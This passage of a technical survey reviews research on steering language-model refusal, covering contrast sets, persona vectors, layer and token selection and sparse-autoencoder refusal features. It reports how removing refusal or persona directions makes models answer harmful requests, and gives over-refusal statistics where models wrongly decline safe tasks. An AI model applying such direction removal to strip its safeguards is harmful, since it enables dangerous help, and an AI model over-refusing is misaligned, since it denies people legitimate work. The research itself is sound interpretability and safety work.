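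On Qwen2-Audio, the balanced rate was 70.2% without steering, 80.0% with the vector from harmful inputs and 79.2% with the vector from safe inputs. The difference between the vectors is smaller than the variation across repeated runs. Compliance with harmful requests differed much more, falling from 51.6% without steering to 10.8% with the harmful-input vector and 27.6% with the safe-input vector. On Kimi-Audio, the safe-input vector gave slightly lower compliance than the harmful-input vector (6.8% against 10.0%) but also a lower balanced rate (83.4% against 88.8%, both up from 61.4% without steering). Lin and colleagues conclude that harmful inputs are the more reliable choice.

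It is perhaps more surprising that the safe-input vector worked at all. Neither side of its contrast contained a harmful request, so whatever increased refusal must have come from the added sentence. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that refusal can be raised without changing how the model represents a request's harmfulness. However, the evidence comes from only two audio-language models and may not carry over to text. When Lin and colleagues applied their method to the text model Qwen2, using harmful inputs, the balanced rate rose by less than one percentage point on each test set, from 88.0% and 95.4%.

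When the prompt is held constant, unwanted differences come mainly from the choice of refusal text. Lin and colleagues replaced their short sentence with a long instruction to inspect the audio for harmful, illegal or dangerous content. Kimi-Audio then complied with fewer harmful requests, but its balanced rate fell from 88.8% to 69.2%, which implies that it refused many more safe ones. The instruction contains many words about danger, so the vector probably included some of the harm component that the design was supposed to exclude.

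The same approach can isolate features much narrower than refusal. Kwon and colleagues gave a model the same harmful prompts with two system prompts, one asking for a bare refusal and the other for a refusal with a reason and a safe alternative. The model refuses in both cases, so the difference vector mainly represents the style of the refusal. The team still subtracted the part of this vector that lay along their refusal direction, since the two kinds of refusal might differ in strength as well as style.

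### Persona

Contrasting opposite instructions can also produce a persona vector, which represents a character the model adopts. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* computes a "compliant" persona vector by asking the same 15 questions under opposite system prompts. Eight prompts instructed the model to give complete, factual answers, and eight instructed it to be evasive, including one that told it to treat every question as potentially dangerous. The researchers kept about 200 replies per side that followed the instructions.

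This is close to a contrast between answering and refusing with the questions held constant. Even so, the persona vector pointed only weakly away from a refusal direction based on harmful and harmless prompts, with a cosine similarity of −0.18 in Llama 3.1 8B and −0.28 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Declining because of an instruction and declining because a request is dangerous seem to be largely separate in these models' activations, even though the replies may look much the same.

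The persona vector nevertheless greatly reduced ordinary refusals. With it added, Llama refused almost none of the harmful prompts and Qwen's refusal rate fell by about half, although more than half of Llama's replies were neither refusals nor harmful answers. Adding the refusal direction at an earlier layer did not restore refusals, but adding it at later layers restored them partly in Llama and fully in Qwen. The researchers conclude that the model still computes a refusal signal, and that the persona determines in the later layers whether the signal affects the reply.

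They also tested this by removing the persona component again. The informative test removed it two layers after the layer where they had added it, which brought refusal rates back to 85.9% in Llama and 75.7% in Qwen. Removing a random direction at that later layer left them at 1.6% and 32.3%. Removing the component at the same layer where they had added it returned Llama's refusal rate to 96.8%, almost its original level, but this is unsurprising because the removal cancels the addition. Removing it at an earlier layer had no effect because nothing had been added there yet.

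The early-layer result also has a problem. Llama's replies in that condition scored only 0.01 out of 3 for harmful information, so adding the refusal direction may have garbled the replies instead of failing to affect them. The researchers acknowledge that adding it at early layers can itself cause failures. The evidence that persona has a late influence is fairly good in these two models, but the evidence that refusal is computed first and then blocked is weaker.

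Both sides of a contrast set therefore need the same system prompt. The study used "You are a helpful assistant" for both harmful and harmless prompts, so any effect of persona on the refusal direction should have largely cancelled out. For the same reason, a refusal vector tested under one persona may work less well when an operator gives the model a different one.

### Wrongly refused and answered safe prompts

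The remaining design looks at refusal where no danger is present. Maskey and colleagues computed two directions in Llama 3.1 8B, one for correct refusals and one for over-refusals:

r = μ(harmful, refused) − μ(safe, answered)

v = μ(safe, refused) − μ(safe, answered)

The safe prompts were ordinary tasks on text that could be sensitive, such as classifying the sentiment of "How to kill a person?". All 48 over-refusals in the main experiment came from the translation and sentiment analysis tasks.

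In a larger set of 3,725 prompts covering twelve tasks, the rate of wrongful refusals varied widely by task. Llama wrongly refused 37% of translation prompts, 28% of sentiment prompts and 24% of requests for keywords, but only one of 186 requests to shuffle the words of a sentence. Its activations also separated more cleanly by task than by refusal. On a scale from −1 to 1, separation reached 0.45 between tasks but only 0.17 between refused and answered prompts within a task. Wrongly refused prompts lay close to answered prompts of the same task and far from harmful prompts that were refused.

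This seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that wrongly refused prompts lay nearer to other refused prompts by the end of the template. The choice of prompts may explain the conflict. Zhao and colleagues used plain requests, whereas Maskey and colleagues wrapped their text in a few fixed task instructions, and differences between those instructions could easily outweigh a difference in refusal. Separation by task also peaked at layer 12, and separation by refusal came later.

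The cosine similarity between r and v was 0.41 at layer 17. Maskey and colleagues read this as partial overlap between correct and mistaken refusal, but the figure is hard to interpret because both vectors subtract the same average. Anything peculiar to the answered prompts, such as blander text, therefore makes the vectors more similar. If the three averages were equally far from one another, the cosine would be 0.5 even if the two refused groups had nothing special in common.

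The causal test, which removed r, gave a clearer result. Correct refusals fell by 45 percentage points and over-refusals by only 30. A method that steered each task separately eliminated the over-refusals but still reduced correct refusals by 35 points.

The case for a task-dependent direction is much weaker outside Llama. Maskey and colleagues computed a separate direction for each task and asked how much of each collection its single best direction could capture:

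| Model | Correct refusals | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

The over-refusal directions were clearly more scattered than the others only in Llama. On the larger set of prompts, the similarity between the overall directions for correct and mistaken refusals was 0.67 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma. This overlap limits what a better contrast set can achieve. Removing the component of r that lies along v would leave about 74% of r's length in Llama and 44% in Gemma, and nobody has shown that a remainder that small would still make Gemma refuse harmful requests.

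## Choosing the layer and token position

One contrast set gives a different mean difference at every layer and token position, so anyone who steers a model has dozens or hundreds of vectors to choose from. They have to pick the layer and token position at which to read the activations, and the layer and token positions at which to add the vector. In Llama 3 8B, for example, Arditi and colleagues read the vector at layer 12, on the marker that ends the user's turn, and added it at layer 12 to every token. Most researchers read and add at the same layer, although the method does not require it. They commonly read at one token and add to many.

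### Testing every candidate

Arditi and colleagues search every combination of layer and post-instruction token, which gives 160 candidate directions in Llama 3 8B. They test each candidate on validation prompts by measuring the log-odds that the reply opens with a refusal, instead of generating full replies. The validation prompts exclude harmful requests that the model already tends to answer and harmless ones that it tends to refuse.

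Each candidate direction gets three scores: the average refusal log-odds on harmless prompts when the direction is added, the average refusal log-odds on harmful prompts when it is removed, and the KL divergence that removing it causes on harmless prompts. The selected direction is the one whose removal lowers refusal the most among the candidates that meet three conditions.

One condition is that adding the vector raises the average log-odds of refusal on harmless prompts above zero, so that a refusal opening becomes more likely than not. A direction that fails this condition may be involved in refusal, but adding it is not enough to cause refusal.

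The KL divergence must also stay below 0.1. In the earlier example with two possible tokens, a shift from 90% and 10% to about 72% and 28% would reach this limit. This condition excludes directions that the model also uses for ordinary replies.

The last condition is that the layer must be in the first 80% of the model's depth. Near the end of the model, activations increasingly represent the specific next token. A vector from there might encode only the word "I", and adding it would produce the first word of a refusal without changing anything more general.

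The winning candidates were:

| Model | Token position | Layer | Depth | Refusal log-odds when added | KL when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | Last | 15 of 24 | 63% | 1.641 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 7B | Last | 17 of 32 | 53% | 1.107 | 0.069 |
| Qwen 14B | Last | 23 of 40 | 58% | 1.606 | 0.014 |
| Qwen 72B | Last | 62 of 80 | 78% | 1.885 | 0.034 |
| Yi 6B | Fifth from last | 20 of 32 | 63% | 1.968 | 0.046 |
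| Yi 34B | Last | 37 of 60 | 62% | 1.865 | 0.069 |
| Gemma 2B | Second from last | 10 of 18 | 56% | 6.709 | 0.067 |
| Gemma 7B | Last | 14 of 28 | 50% | 6.851 | 0.091 |
| Llama 2 7B | Last | 14 of 32 | 44% | 5.941 | 0.073 |
| Llama 2 13B | Last | 26 of 40 | 65% | 2.794 | 0.092 |
| Llama 2 70B | Last | 21 of 80 | 26% | 5.191 | 0.036 |
| Llama 3 8B | Fifth from last | 12 of 32 | 38% | 7.681 | 0.064 |
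| Llama 3 70B | Fifth from last | 25 of 80 | 31% | 0.126 | 0.021 |

The selected vector came from the last token in nine of the 13 models. In both Llama 3 models, it came from the end-of-turn marker immediately after the request. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the token before this marker grouped by harmfulness more than by refusal, so the two Llama 3 vectors may contain more of the harm component than vectors from just before the reply.

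Llama 3 70B barely passed the first condition, with log-odds of 0.126 (a probability of about 53%), compared with 7.681 (more than 99.9%) for Llama 3 8B. The first condition only sets a minimum, and the final ranking depends on removing the direction, so the procedure may have passed over a candidate that induced refusal more strongly. Ranking candidates by the effect of adding them would make more sense for someone who wants a model to refuse more. The KL condition is also measured with the direction removed, so it is weak evidence about the side effects of adding the vector.

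The selected depths range from 26% to 78% and follow no clear pattern, even within the Llama 2 family. Some of this spread could come from near-ties, since the table shows only the top choice for each model. When *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* repeated the search on Qwen 7B with other prompts, it selected layer 14 instead of layer 17, again at the last token. In Llama 3 8B, the same researchers used layer 12 and the end-of-turn marker for removal, as Arditi and colleagues had, but layer 16 and the second-to-last token for adding. The best site for removing a direction to show that refusal depends on it may therefore differ from the best site for adding one to cause refusal.

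### Other ways to choose a layer

The search above requires knowing how a model begins its refusals. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, point out that it also misses refusals with other openings, such as "Here's why I cannot help". They compare activations instead. First they find the 10% of layers where harmful and harmless prompts have the least similar activations. At those layers, they look for the candidate with the highest value of

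cos(harmless with vector added, harmful) + cos(harmful with direction removed, harmless)

where each term compares two average activations. A good candidate makes steered harmless prompts look like ordinary harmful ones inside the model, and the reverse.

To test this, the team ran the validation prompts under a system prompt that made models refuse everything, so a method based on replies would have had no differences to compare. In five of six models, the vector chosen this way induced refusals on harmless test prompts at a rate within six percentage points of one chosen under normal conditions. In Llama 3.1 70B, the rate fell by 24 points, to 46%. The similarity score is also biased, because adding a full mean difference moves the harmless average towards the harmful one by construction. High similarity is therefore less informative at layers close to the one where the vector was added.

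Maskey and colleagues project each activation onto the refusal direction and choose the layer with the largest gap between the mean for refused harmful prompts and the mean for answered harmless ones. This requires no steered runs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gap peaked at layers 11 and 17, and they used layer 11. If the direction has length 1, the gap equals the length of the mean difference. Unlike d′, the gap doesn't account for the spread within each group.

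Using a fixed fraction of depth is simpler still. *Steering Awareness* (2025) adds vectors for various concepts about two thirds of the way through the model. In Llama 2 70B that would be around layer 53, whereas Arditi and colleagues chose layer 21. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* places its early site at 0.36 of the depth, which is layer 12 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 10 in Qwen 2.5 7B, but its steering experiments used layer 14 in both. The researchers say that adding refusal is sensitive to the layer and that they checked their choice on harmless requests, which may be why they departed from the formula.

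For SAE features, the choice of layer often depends on which SAEs have already been trained. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* had SAEs for layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B and found no public SAE for its Qwen model. It warns that this may bias its analysis towards later layers. O'Brien and colleagues steered Phi-3 Mini with an SAE at layer 6. If an SAE feature and a mean difference come from different layers, a comparison between them can partly reflect the difference in layer.

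### The best layer for detection and the best for steering

Choosing the layer with the best separation assumes that a vector steers best where it detects best, which is doubtful. The two groups may be easy to tell apart in a late layer, but little computation remains in which an added vector could change the reply. If the vector is added in an early layer, later computation may cancel its effect. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that the effect of adding probe weights at layer 8 disappeared within a few layers, while adding them across a range of layers carried the effect through to the output. This fading is not universal, since Arditi and colleagues' vectors worked from a single layer.

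Two studies directly measured which layers are best for detection and which are best for steering. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, studied emotion in three models that accept text, audio and images. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, studied three behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and searched for the block of five neighbouring layers that worked best for steering.

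| Model and concept | Best layer for detection | Best layer or block for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Omni, emotion | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal, emotion | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, emotion | 10 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, high-stakes situations | 20 | 6–10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

The best layers for detection and steering coincide only for deception. In Qwen, Wang and colleagues added a vector for joy at layer 27, the best layer for detection, and the probability that a classifier assigned to joy rose by only 0.02, the same as with a random direction. Steering at layer 18 raised it by 0.15, though the confidence interval just includes zero. The team's headline 26-fold difference compares layer 27 with steering at four layers at once. The difference between layers 27 and 18 alone is about sevenfold.

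Wang and colleagues propose a formula for these results:

steering effect at layer L ∝ max(0, accuracy(L) − θ) × max(0, last layer − L − τ)

The first factor is how well the model represents the concept, and the second is how many layers remain to act on it. The team fits the thresholds θ and τ separately for each model. With θ = 0.54, τ = 0 and a last layer of 27, an accuracy of 0.74 at layer 20 would give 0.20 × 7 = 1.4, while an accuracy of 0.80 at layer 25 would give only 0.26 × 2 = 0.52.

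The formula matched the best layer exactly in Qwen and missed by one layer in Phi-4. This is weak support, because a formula with two adjustable thresholds should usually be able to match one number. In MiniCPM it missed by nine layers even after fitting. MiniCPM is also a poor test of where steering works, because steering it towards joy at four layers had no clear effect.

Wang and colleagues conclude that steering works best between 48% and 74% of the way through the layers in every model. Bajwa and Poesio's blocks are all at or below the bottom of that range. The difference may be due to which tokens each group steered. Bajwa and Poesio added the vector to the tokens of a transcript and then asked the model a yes-or-no question about it. The vector could affect the answer only if later layers carried its effect from the transcript to the end of the prompt, which favours adding it at an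 early layer. Wang and colleagues steered the tokens being generated, where a vector added at a later layer can still change the next word. If this explanation is right, the best layer depends on which tokens one steers.

Hundia and colleagues provide the best evidence for choosing layers by separation. They ranked 22 layers by d′ and compared the top-ranked layer with a full search that steered at each of those layers at five strengths, or 110 runs per behaviour. On multiple-choice questions, the layer with the highest d′ gave a median of 83% of the best possible improvement, and the best of the top three gave 97%. On free text, with vectors read just before the reply, the figures were 80% and 99%. The top-ranked layer sometimes did badly. For hallucination in Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.44 out of 1, while the best layer scored 0.97. The team did not test layers before the tenth, and two of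 Bajwa and Poesio's best blocks lie mostly in those earlier layers.

Part of the disagreement may come from how each study measures separation. If both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A d′ of 4 gives an AUROC of 0.998 and a d′ of 8 gives almost exactly 1, so AUROC is a poor way to rank layers that already separate the groups well. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), AUROC at the layer the researchers used was within 0.006 of the best layer's for every model and concept.

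Even with a better measure, the relationship between separation and steering benefit probably varies from case to case. In speech recognition models, *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found that the correlation between a layer's probe accuracy and its steering benefit was 0.004 in one setting and 0.64 in another. None of these studies tested refusal. Maskey and colleagues' gap did peak within one layer of both sites that *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* used in Llama 3 8B, a closely related model. But the gap has two peaks, so the match could easily be a coincidence. Separation seems good enough to narrow the choice to a few layers, which still need to be tested with the vector added.

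### Which tokens to read and which to steer

Refusal studies usually read activations at the post-instruction tokens, by which point the model has processed the whole request. In an ordinary chat model, tokens before the request cannot attend to it, so the harmful and harmless averages are identical there and their difference is zero. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) considers positions before the request because a diffusion language model lets every token attend to the whole prompt.

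Hundia and colleagues' results support reading activations just before the reply. With the best layer in each case, vectors read there had an average behaviour score of 0.95 across five behaviours and three models, compared with 0.89 for vectors averaged over the whole reply and 0.71 for vectors read at the last token of the finished reply. These vectors came from opposite system prompts, so the ranking may not hold for a contrast between harmful and harmless requests.

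A vector computed at one token position may not suit others. Adding it with α = 1 moves the harmless average onto the harmful average only at the position where the researchers measured both. At a word in the middle of the request, the two averages may differ in another way or hardly at all. Bajwa and Poesio left single-token vectors out of their steering tests partly for this reason. Steering can still work despite the mismatch, since Arditi and colleagues used single-token vectors to make all 13 models refuse harmless requests.

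An appendix to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* provides the most direct evidence on whether to steer some tokens or all of them. The experiments applied SAE-based refusal directions in Gemma 2 9B to only the prompt, only the reply, or both. In the reply, they added the vector at every token, every second token or every third. Steering more often needed less strength for the same effect, but the trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones stayed essentially the same. In this model, steering fewer tokens seems to weaken the steering without making it more specific.

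Other methods vary the strength from token to token. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) argues that an instruction in the prompt already acts like steering with a different strength at each token, and tries to reproduce that pattern. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) offers a choice between steering all tokens and only generated ones, and includes a method that moves each activation only as far as a target. With m as the boundary between the two groups and s as the target:

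h' = h + (s − v̂·h) v̂, if v̂·h < m

Activations already past the boundary don't move. In the earlier two-number example, the harmless average projects to 2.8 and the harmful average to 7.8. With a target of 7.8, the method would move the harmless average by 5 and leave the harmful average unchanged. This avoids pushing activations far beyond their normal range. The method makes sense for a trait that every reply should have, such as honesty, but for refusal it would push harmless requests hardest. A refusal vector would need an extra condition to limit steering to requests the model should refuse.

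### Why strengths cannot be compared across models

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* scales its refusal directions to length 1 and uses strengths of 100 for Gemma 2 9B, 15 for Qwen 7B and 2.5 for Llama 3 8B. Activation lengths differ greatly between models, and each attention or MLP block rescales its input to a standard size, so the effect of steering depends mainly on the strength relative to the activation's length. The gap in strengths therefore doesn't mean that Gemma is 40 times harder to steer than Llama. For example, a strength of 100 changes an activation of length 400 by the same proportion as a strength of 2.5 changes one of length 10.

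These three strengths also differ in how useful their steering is. With most of the directions, the models refused nearly all the test prompts at these strengths, both harmless and harmful. Once refusal is close to 100%, a much larger strength would give almost the same result.

Some studies measure strength in units other than the raw or length-1 vector. Wang and colleagues measure the push as a fraction of the activation's length, so a push of 5 on an activation of length 50 has a strength of 0.1. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* rescales its vectors to the length of another vector from the same layer, so its refusal strength of 2 means twice that length. Converting to or from Wang and colleagues' unit requires both the vector's length and the typical activation length.

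The number of layers also affects the total steering strength. In Bajwa and Poesio's method, a strength of 1 equals the distance between the two averages, as with Arditi and colleagues' raw vectors, but they add a vector at each of five neighbouring layers. Because the residual stream carries each addition forward, the total could approach five times that distance if the vectors point in similar directions and nothing cancels them.

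Steering by the same amount, measured in the same units, can have very different effects. Arditi and colleagues added the full mean difference in every model, but the refusal log-odds in the table of selected candidates vary widely.

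## Finding refusal features with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder can split a mean difference into parts, so researchers can steer with only some of them. Choosing among the features is the hard part, because the autoencoder learns them without labels and researchers must search 16,000 or more for the few that make a model refuse.

### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

The encoder turns an activation h into a long list of feature activations z, most of which are zero. The decoder turns this sparse code back into an estimate of the activation, ĥ:

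z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets low values to zero. The simplest choice for σ, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature j has one column of W_dec, its decoder direction dⱼ, so the estimate is a weighted sum of directions:

ĥ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Training minimizes a loss with two terms:

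loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors and the second penalizes active features, with λ setting the balance. Suppose activations had two numbers and an SAE had three features, with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and no offset. The SAE could reconstruct (3, 4) exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. The sparsity penalty is 7λ with the first two features and 5λ with the third alone, so training favours the single feature. If refusal corresponded to the direction (0.6, 0.8), the penalty could lead the SAE to learn a separate feature for it.

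The same penalty makes active features too weak. With only the third feature active, at value z, the loss is (5 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 5 − λ/2 instead of 5. The JumpReLU variant avoids this. Each feature learns a threshold θ, and with u as the feature's value before σ:

JumpReLU(u) = u if u > θ, and 0 otherwise

The loss then adds a penalty of λ for each active feature, however strongly it is active. The number of active features changes in jumps, so ordinary gradients can't be used to adjust the thresholds, and training relies on an approximation.

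A Top-k SAE instead keeps the k largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero, so every token has the same number of active features, whereas JumpReLU lets the number vary. Gemma Scope, Google's public SAE collection for its Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU, and Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B, uses Top-k. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses JumpReLU in its SAEs for Qwen3 chat models. These SAEs have about 16,000 or 65,000 features, with a target of 80 or 160 active per token.

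### Encoder for detection, decoder for steering

Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder direction, which the feature adds to the reconstruction. The two generally differ because, to detect a concept well, the encoder vector must not respond to other concepts that overlap with it.

Suppose refusal has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and politeness has the direction (1, 0). A detector for refusal should respond to the first and give zero for the second. The vector (0, 1.25) does this, since its dot product with (0.6, 0.8) is 1 and with (1, 0) is 0. But it is a poor vector for steering. Adding (0.6, 0.8) to an activation changes refusal alone, while adding (0, 1.25) would also make the model less polite, because it equals about 1.56 units of refusal minus 0.94 units of politeness.

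Jørgensen and Hansen treat decoder directions as the features because the encoder's weights partly reflect what the detector has to cancel, while the decoder's weights describe what the activation is made of. This reasoning depends on the SAE having found the right parts, which training does not guarantee.

### Clamping a feature

One way to steer is to add a feature's decoder direction as a fixed vector, as He and colleagues do. Another is clamping, which sets the feature's activation to a chosen value α. The SAE encodes the model's activation, α replaces the feature's value in the code, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the edited code.

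The rebuilt activation is imperfect even without an edit. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore compute the reconstruction error e = h − ĥ before editing and add it back afterwards. For feature j, everything except the edited term then cancels:

h' = h + (α − zⱼ)dⱼ

When the reconstruction error is added back, clamping a feature to α is the same as adding its decoder direction with a strength of α minus the feature's current activation. If α is 12, the strength is 12 on a token where the feature is inactive and 3 where its activation is 9. Where its activation is 15, the strength is −3, so clamping would weaken the feature. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, adds a fixed amount instead to avoid this change of sign.

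Some researchers multiply the feature's activation by a constant c. The three edits compare as follows:

| Edit | Change to the activation | Change if the feature is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed vector | αdⱼ | αdⱼ |
| Clamp at α | (α − zⱼ)dⱼ | αdⱼ |
| Multiply by c | (c − 1)zⱼdⱼ | None |

Clamping keeps a feature's activation from becoming extreme, but it doesn't make refusal steering more specific. Clamping at a high value changes activations most on harmless requests, as does moving each activation to a fixed target, because a refusal feature is usually inactive on those requests. Multiplying the feature's activation changes harmless requests least, but it cannot help with a harmful request that doesn't activate the feature.

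If the error is not added back, the model continues from the reconstruction, and every token loses the part of its activation that the SAE failed to capture. O'Brien and colleagues do not add it back, so their method can change the model's behaviour even before they clamp a feature. The effect can be large. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) replaced one layer's activations with reconstructions in Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. With the better of their two SAEs for chat text, the model's average prediction loss rose by 0.39, which means that the geometric mean of the probability it gave to the correct next token fell by about a third. When a clamped feature is compared with a mean difference, some of the apparent damage from steering may therefore be reconstruction error.

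### Features that are active during refusals

The quickest way to find candidate features is to look at a single refusal. He and colleagues, following O'Brien and colleagues, paired a request for a guide to hacking a computer system with a reply that declined. They kept the features that were active on at least five tokens of the reply, tested them and chose the most effective. The testing is essential because the reply also apologizes, uses the first person and mentions computer systems. Features for any of these could be active on several tokens, and one example isn't enough to tell them apart from a refusal feature.

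*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* uses many prompts and compares how often each feature is active at the token just before the reply:

Δⱼ = share of refused harmful prompts with feature j active − share of answered harmless prompts with feature j active

A feature that is active on 90% of the refused prompts and 10% of the answered ones scores 0.8, while one that is active on every prompt scores 0. The researchers average the decoder directions of the ten highest-scoring features and add the result as a fixed vector. When they tested 1 to 15 features, smaller sets were unstable and larger ones added noise. The average is also shorter than the individual directions. If the ten directions were perpendicular and had length 1, their average would have length 0.32, and the strength of 60 that the study uses for Gemma would move an activation by only about 19.

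Like a mean difference between harmful and harmless prompts, this score mixes danger with refusal, so features for either can rank highly. A language model labelled some of the features that recurred across types of refusal as harmful requests or prohibited content. For each prompt, the researchers also summed the selected features' decoder directions, weighted by activation. The result closely matched the corresponding mean difference, with an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.97. Steering with these features also raised refusal of harmless prompts, as their similarity to the mean difference would suggest.

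Jørgensen and Hansen match features to labelled data more strictly. They count a feature as detecting a label in a text if it is active on more than a certain share of the tokens, and choose the share that works best. They then score the match with a version of F1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

TP is the number of texts that have the label and activate the feature, FP the number that activate it without having the label, and FN the number that have the label without activating it. The weight w corrects for how common the label is, since ordinary F1 favours common labels. It is calculated as if only a chosen fraction π₀ of texts had the label:

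w = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

where π is the label's actual share. Jørgensen and Hansen set π₀ to 0.001. For a label on half the texts, each false positive then counts 999 times, so only features that are almost never active without the label score well.

They matched features to topic tags on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The selected features did better than earlier SAE results on AxBench, a general steering benchmark. They did not test the method on refusal. Such a strict score, applied to refused and answered prompts, would probably rank narrow features, such as one for refusing a particular kind of request, above a feature that is active in most refusals but occasionally elsewhere.

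Ranking features by activity also assumes that a higher score means a stronger steering effect. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) questioned this assumption for sentiment, toxicity and conflicts between a text and the model's stored knowledge. They kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with features chosen at random from ranks 51 to 150. Some of the 32 random sets steered better than the original top 100. A few would probably do so by chance, so this is only modest evidence against the ranking.

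Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several similar features. Some of these features may rank low even though they steer well. To address this, they add features whose decoder directions resemble those of the top-ranked ones. This raised the success rate in all 24 of their comparisons, but the median gain was only about 1.2 percentage points. If refusal is split in the same way, choosing only the best feature would miss part of it.

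### Features that change the output

We cannot tell from a feature's activity what adding it will do. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) give an example close to refusal in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. They studied features that were labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because they were most active on such text. Steering with these features made Qwen3 1.7B write in a contemplative voice and Gemma 2 2B write as a collective "we".

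Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, searched for features that increase the refusal direction further on in the model. In Gemma 2 2B, they computed a mean-difference refusal direction r̂ at layer 15. They then calculated how its strength at the last prompt token would respond to small changes at layer 5. With gᵢ as the gradient for prompt token i, the score of feature j is

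scoreⱼ = g₁·dⱼ + g₂·dⱼ + … , where gᵢ = ∂(r̂·h at layer 15, last token) / ∂(h at layer 5, token i)

A score of 2 means that adding a small amount ε of the feature at every prompt token should raise the projection onto the refusal direction by about 2ε. The approximation becomes less reliable as ε grows, so they also tested the top features by adding them at full strength.

They used three harmless prompts that they thought were close to the border between answering and refusing. For "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", the top features concerned sexual content, sexual violence and domination. Adding any of these to the prompt tokens made the model refuse, and the refusals mentioned the added concept. For a question about getting a client to pay for a service, a feature for scams made the model refuse to help with scamming people.

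As one reader pointed out, the model may have produced these reasons only after settling on a refusal. The gradients and the effect of adding each feature are better evidence. But three handwritten prompts are too few to show how general the method is, and the team chose layer 5 arbitrarily. They also expect the method to work less well on prompts the model already refuses, where the refusal direction may be saturated and its gradient small.

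These features are highly specific to the request. A feature for infectious disease may make the model refuse a laboratory question but have no effect on one about money. The method is therefore more useful for explaining a particular refusal than for finding one vector that works on all requests.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure a feature's effect on output without using a target direction. They multiply its decoder direction by the model's output weights, which gives a list of the 20 tokens it most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they boost the feature once on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the listed token that ranks highest in the model's predictions. With p as that token's probability:

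P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × p

The output score is P with the feature boosted minus P without it. One Gemma feature that was active on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Boosting it moderately had no visible effect, and boosting it strongly made the model repeat "school". A feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and boosting it made the model write coherent sentences about hair.

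Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the model, input scores were high and output scores were near zero, and the reverse was true in the last third. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 roughly doubled the number of concept-related words in steered text, from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4 per passage.

The output score suits refusal less well. It is high for features that promote particular words, so a feature that only makes "sorry" more likely could score well. Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers to avoid this risk. Both scores are also low in the middle layers, where many refusal directions work best. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes that a feature can have a coherent effect without promoting the same set of words in every context. A low output score is therefore weak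 evidence that a middle-layer feature cannot cause refusal.

### Why a danger feature may not cause refusal

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) separated features that represent harm from features that produce refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. At each layer, they first took the ten features whose decoder directions were most similar to the mean-difference refusal direction. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the model opening its reply with "I", the usual start of a refusal. Using the estimate alone often selected irrelevant features, because it depended on a single output token.

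They repeated this for seven categories of harmful request. The team treated the features that appeared in every category, seven in Gemma and ten in Llama, as refusal features, and those that appeared in only some categories as harm features.

An experiment tested whether harm features activate refusal features by turning the harm features down and measuring the refusal features at the end of the chat template, where the refusal features are most active. A control experiment did the same with 100 times as many randomly chosen features.

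| Model | Fall in refusal features after changing harm features | Fall after changing random features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 19% |

The probability of opening with "I" also fell much more than it did with the random features. Harm features therefore help activate refusal features, but about half of the refusal features' activity remained without them.

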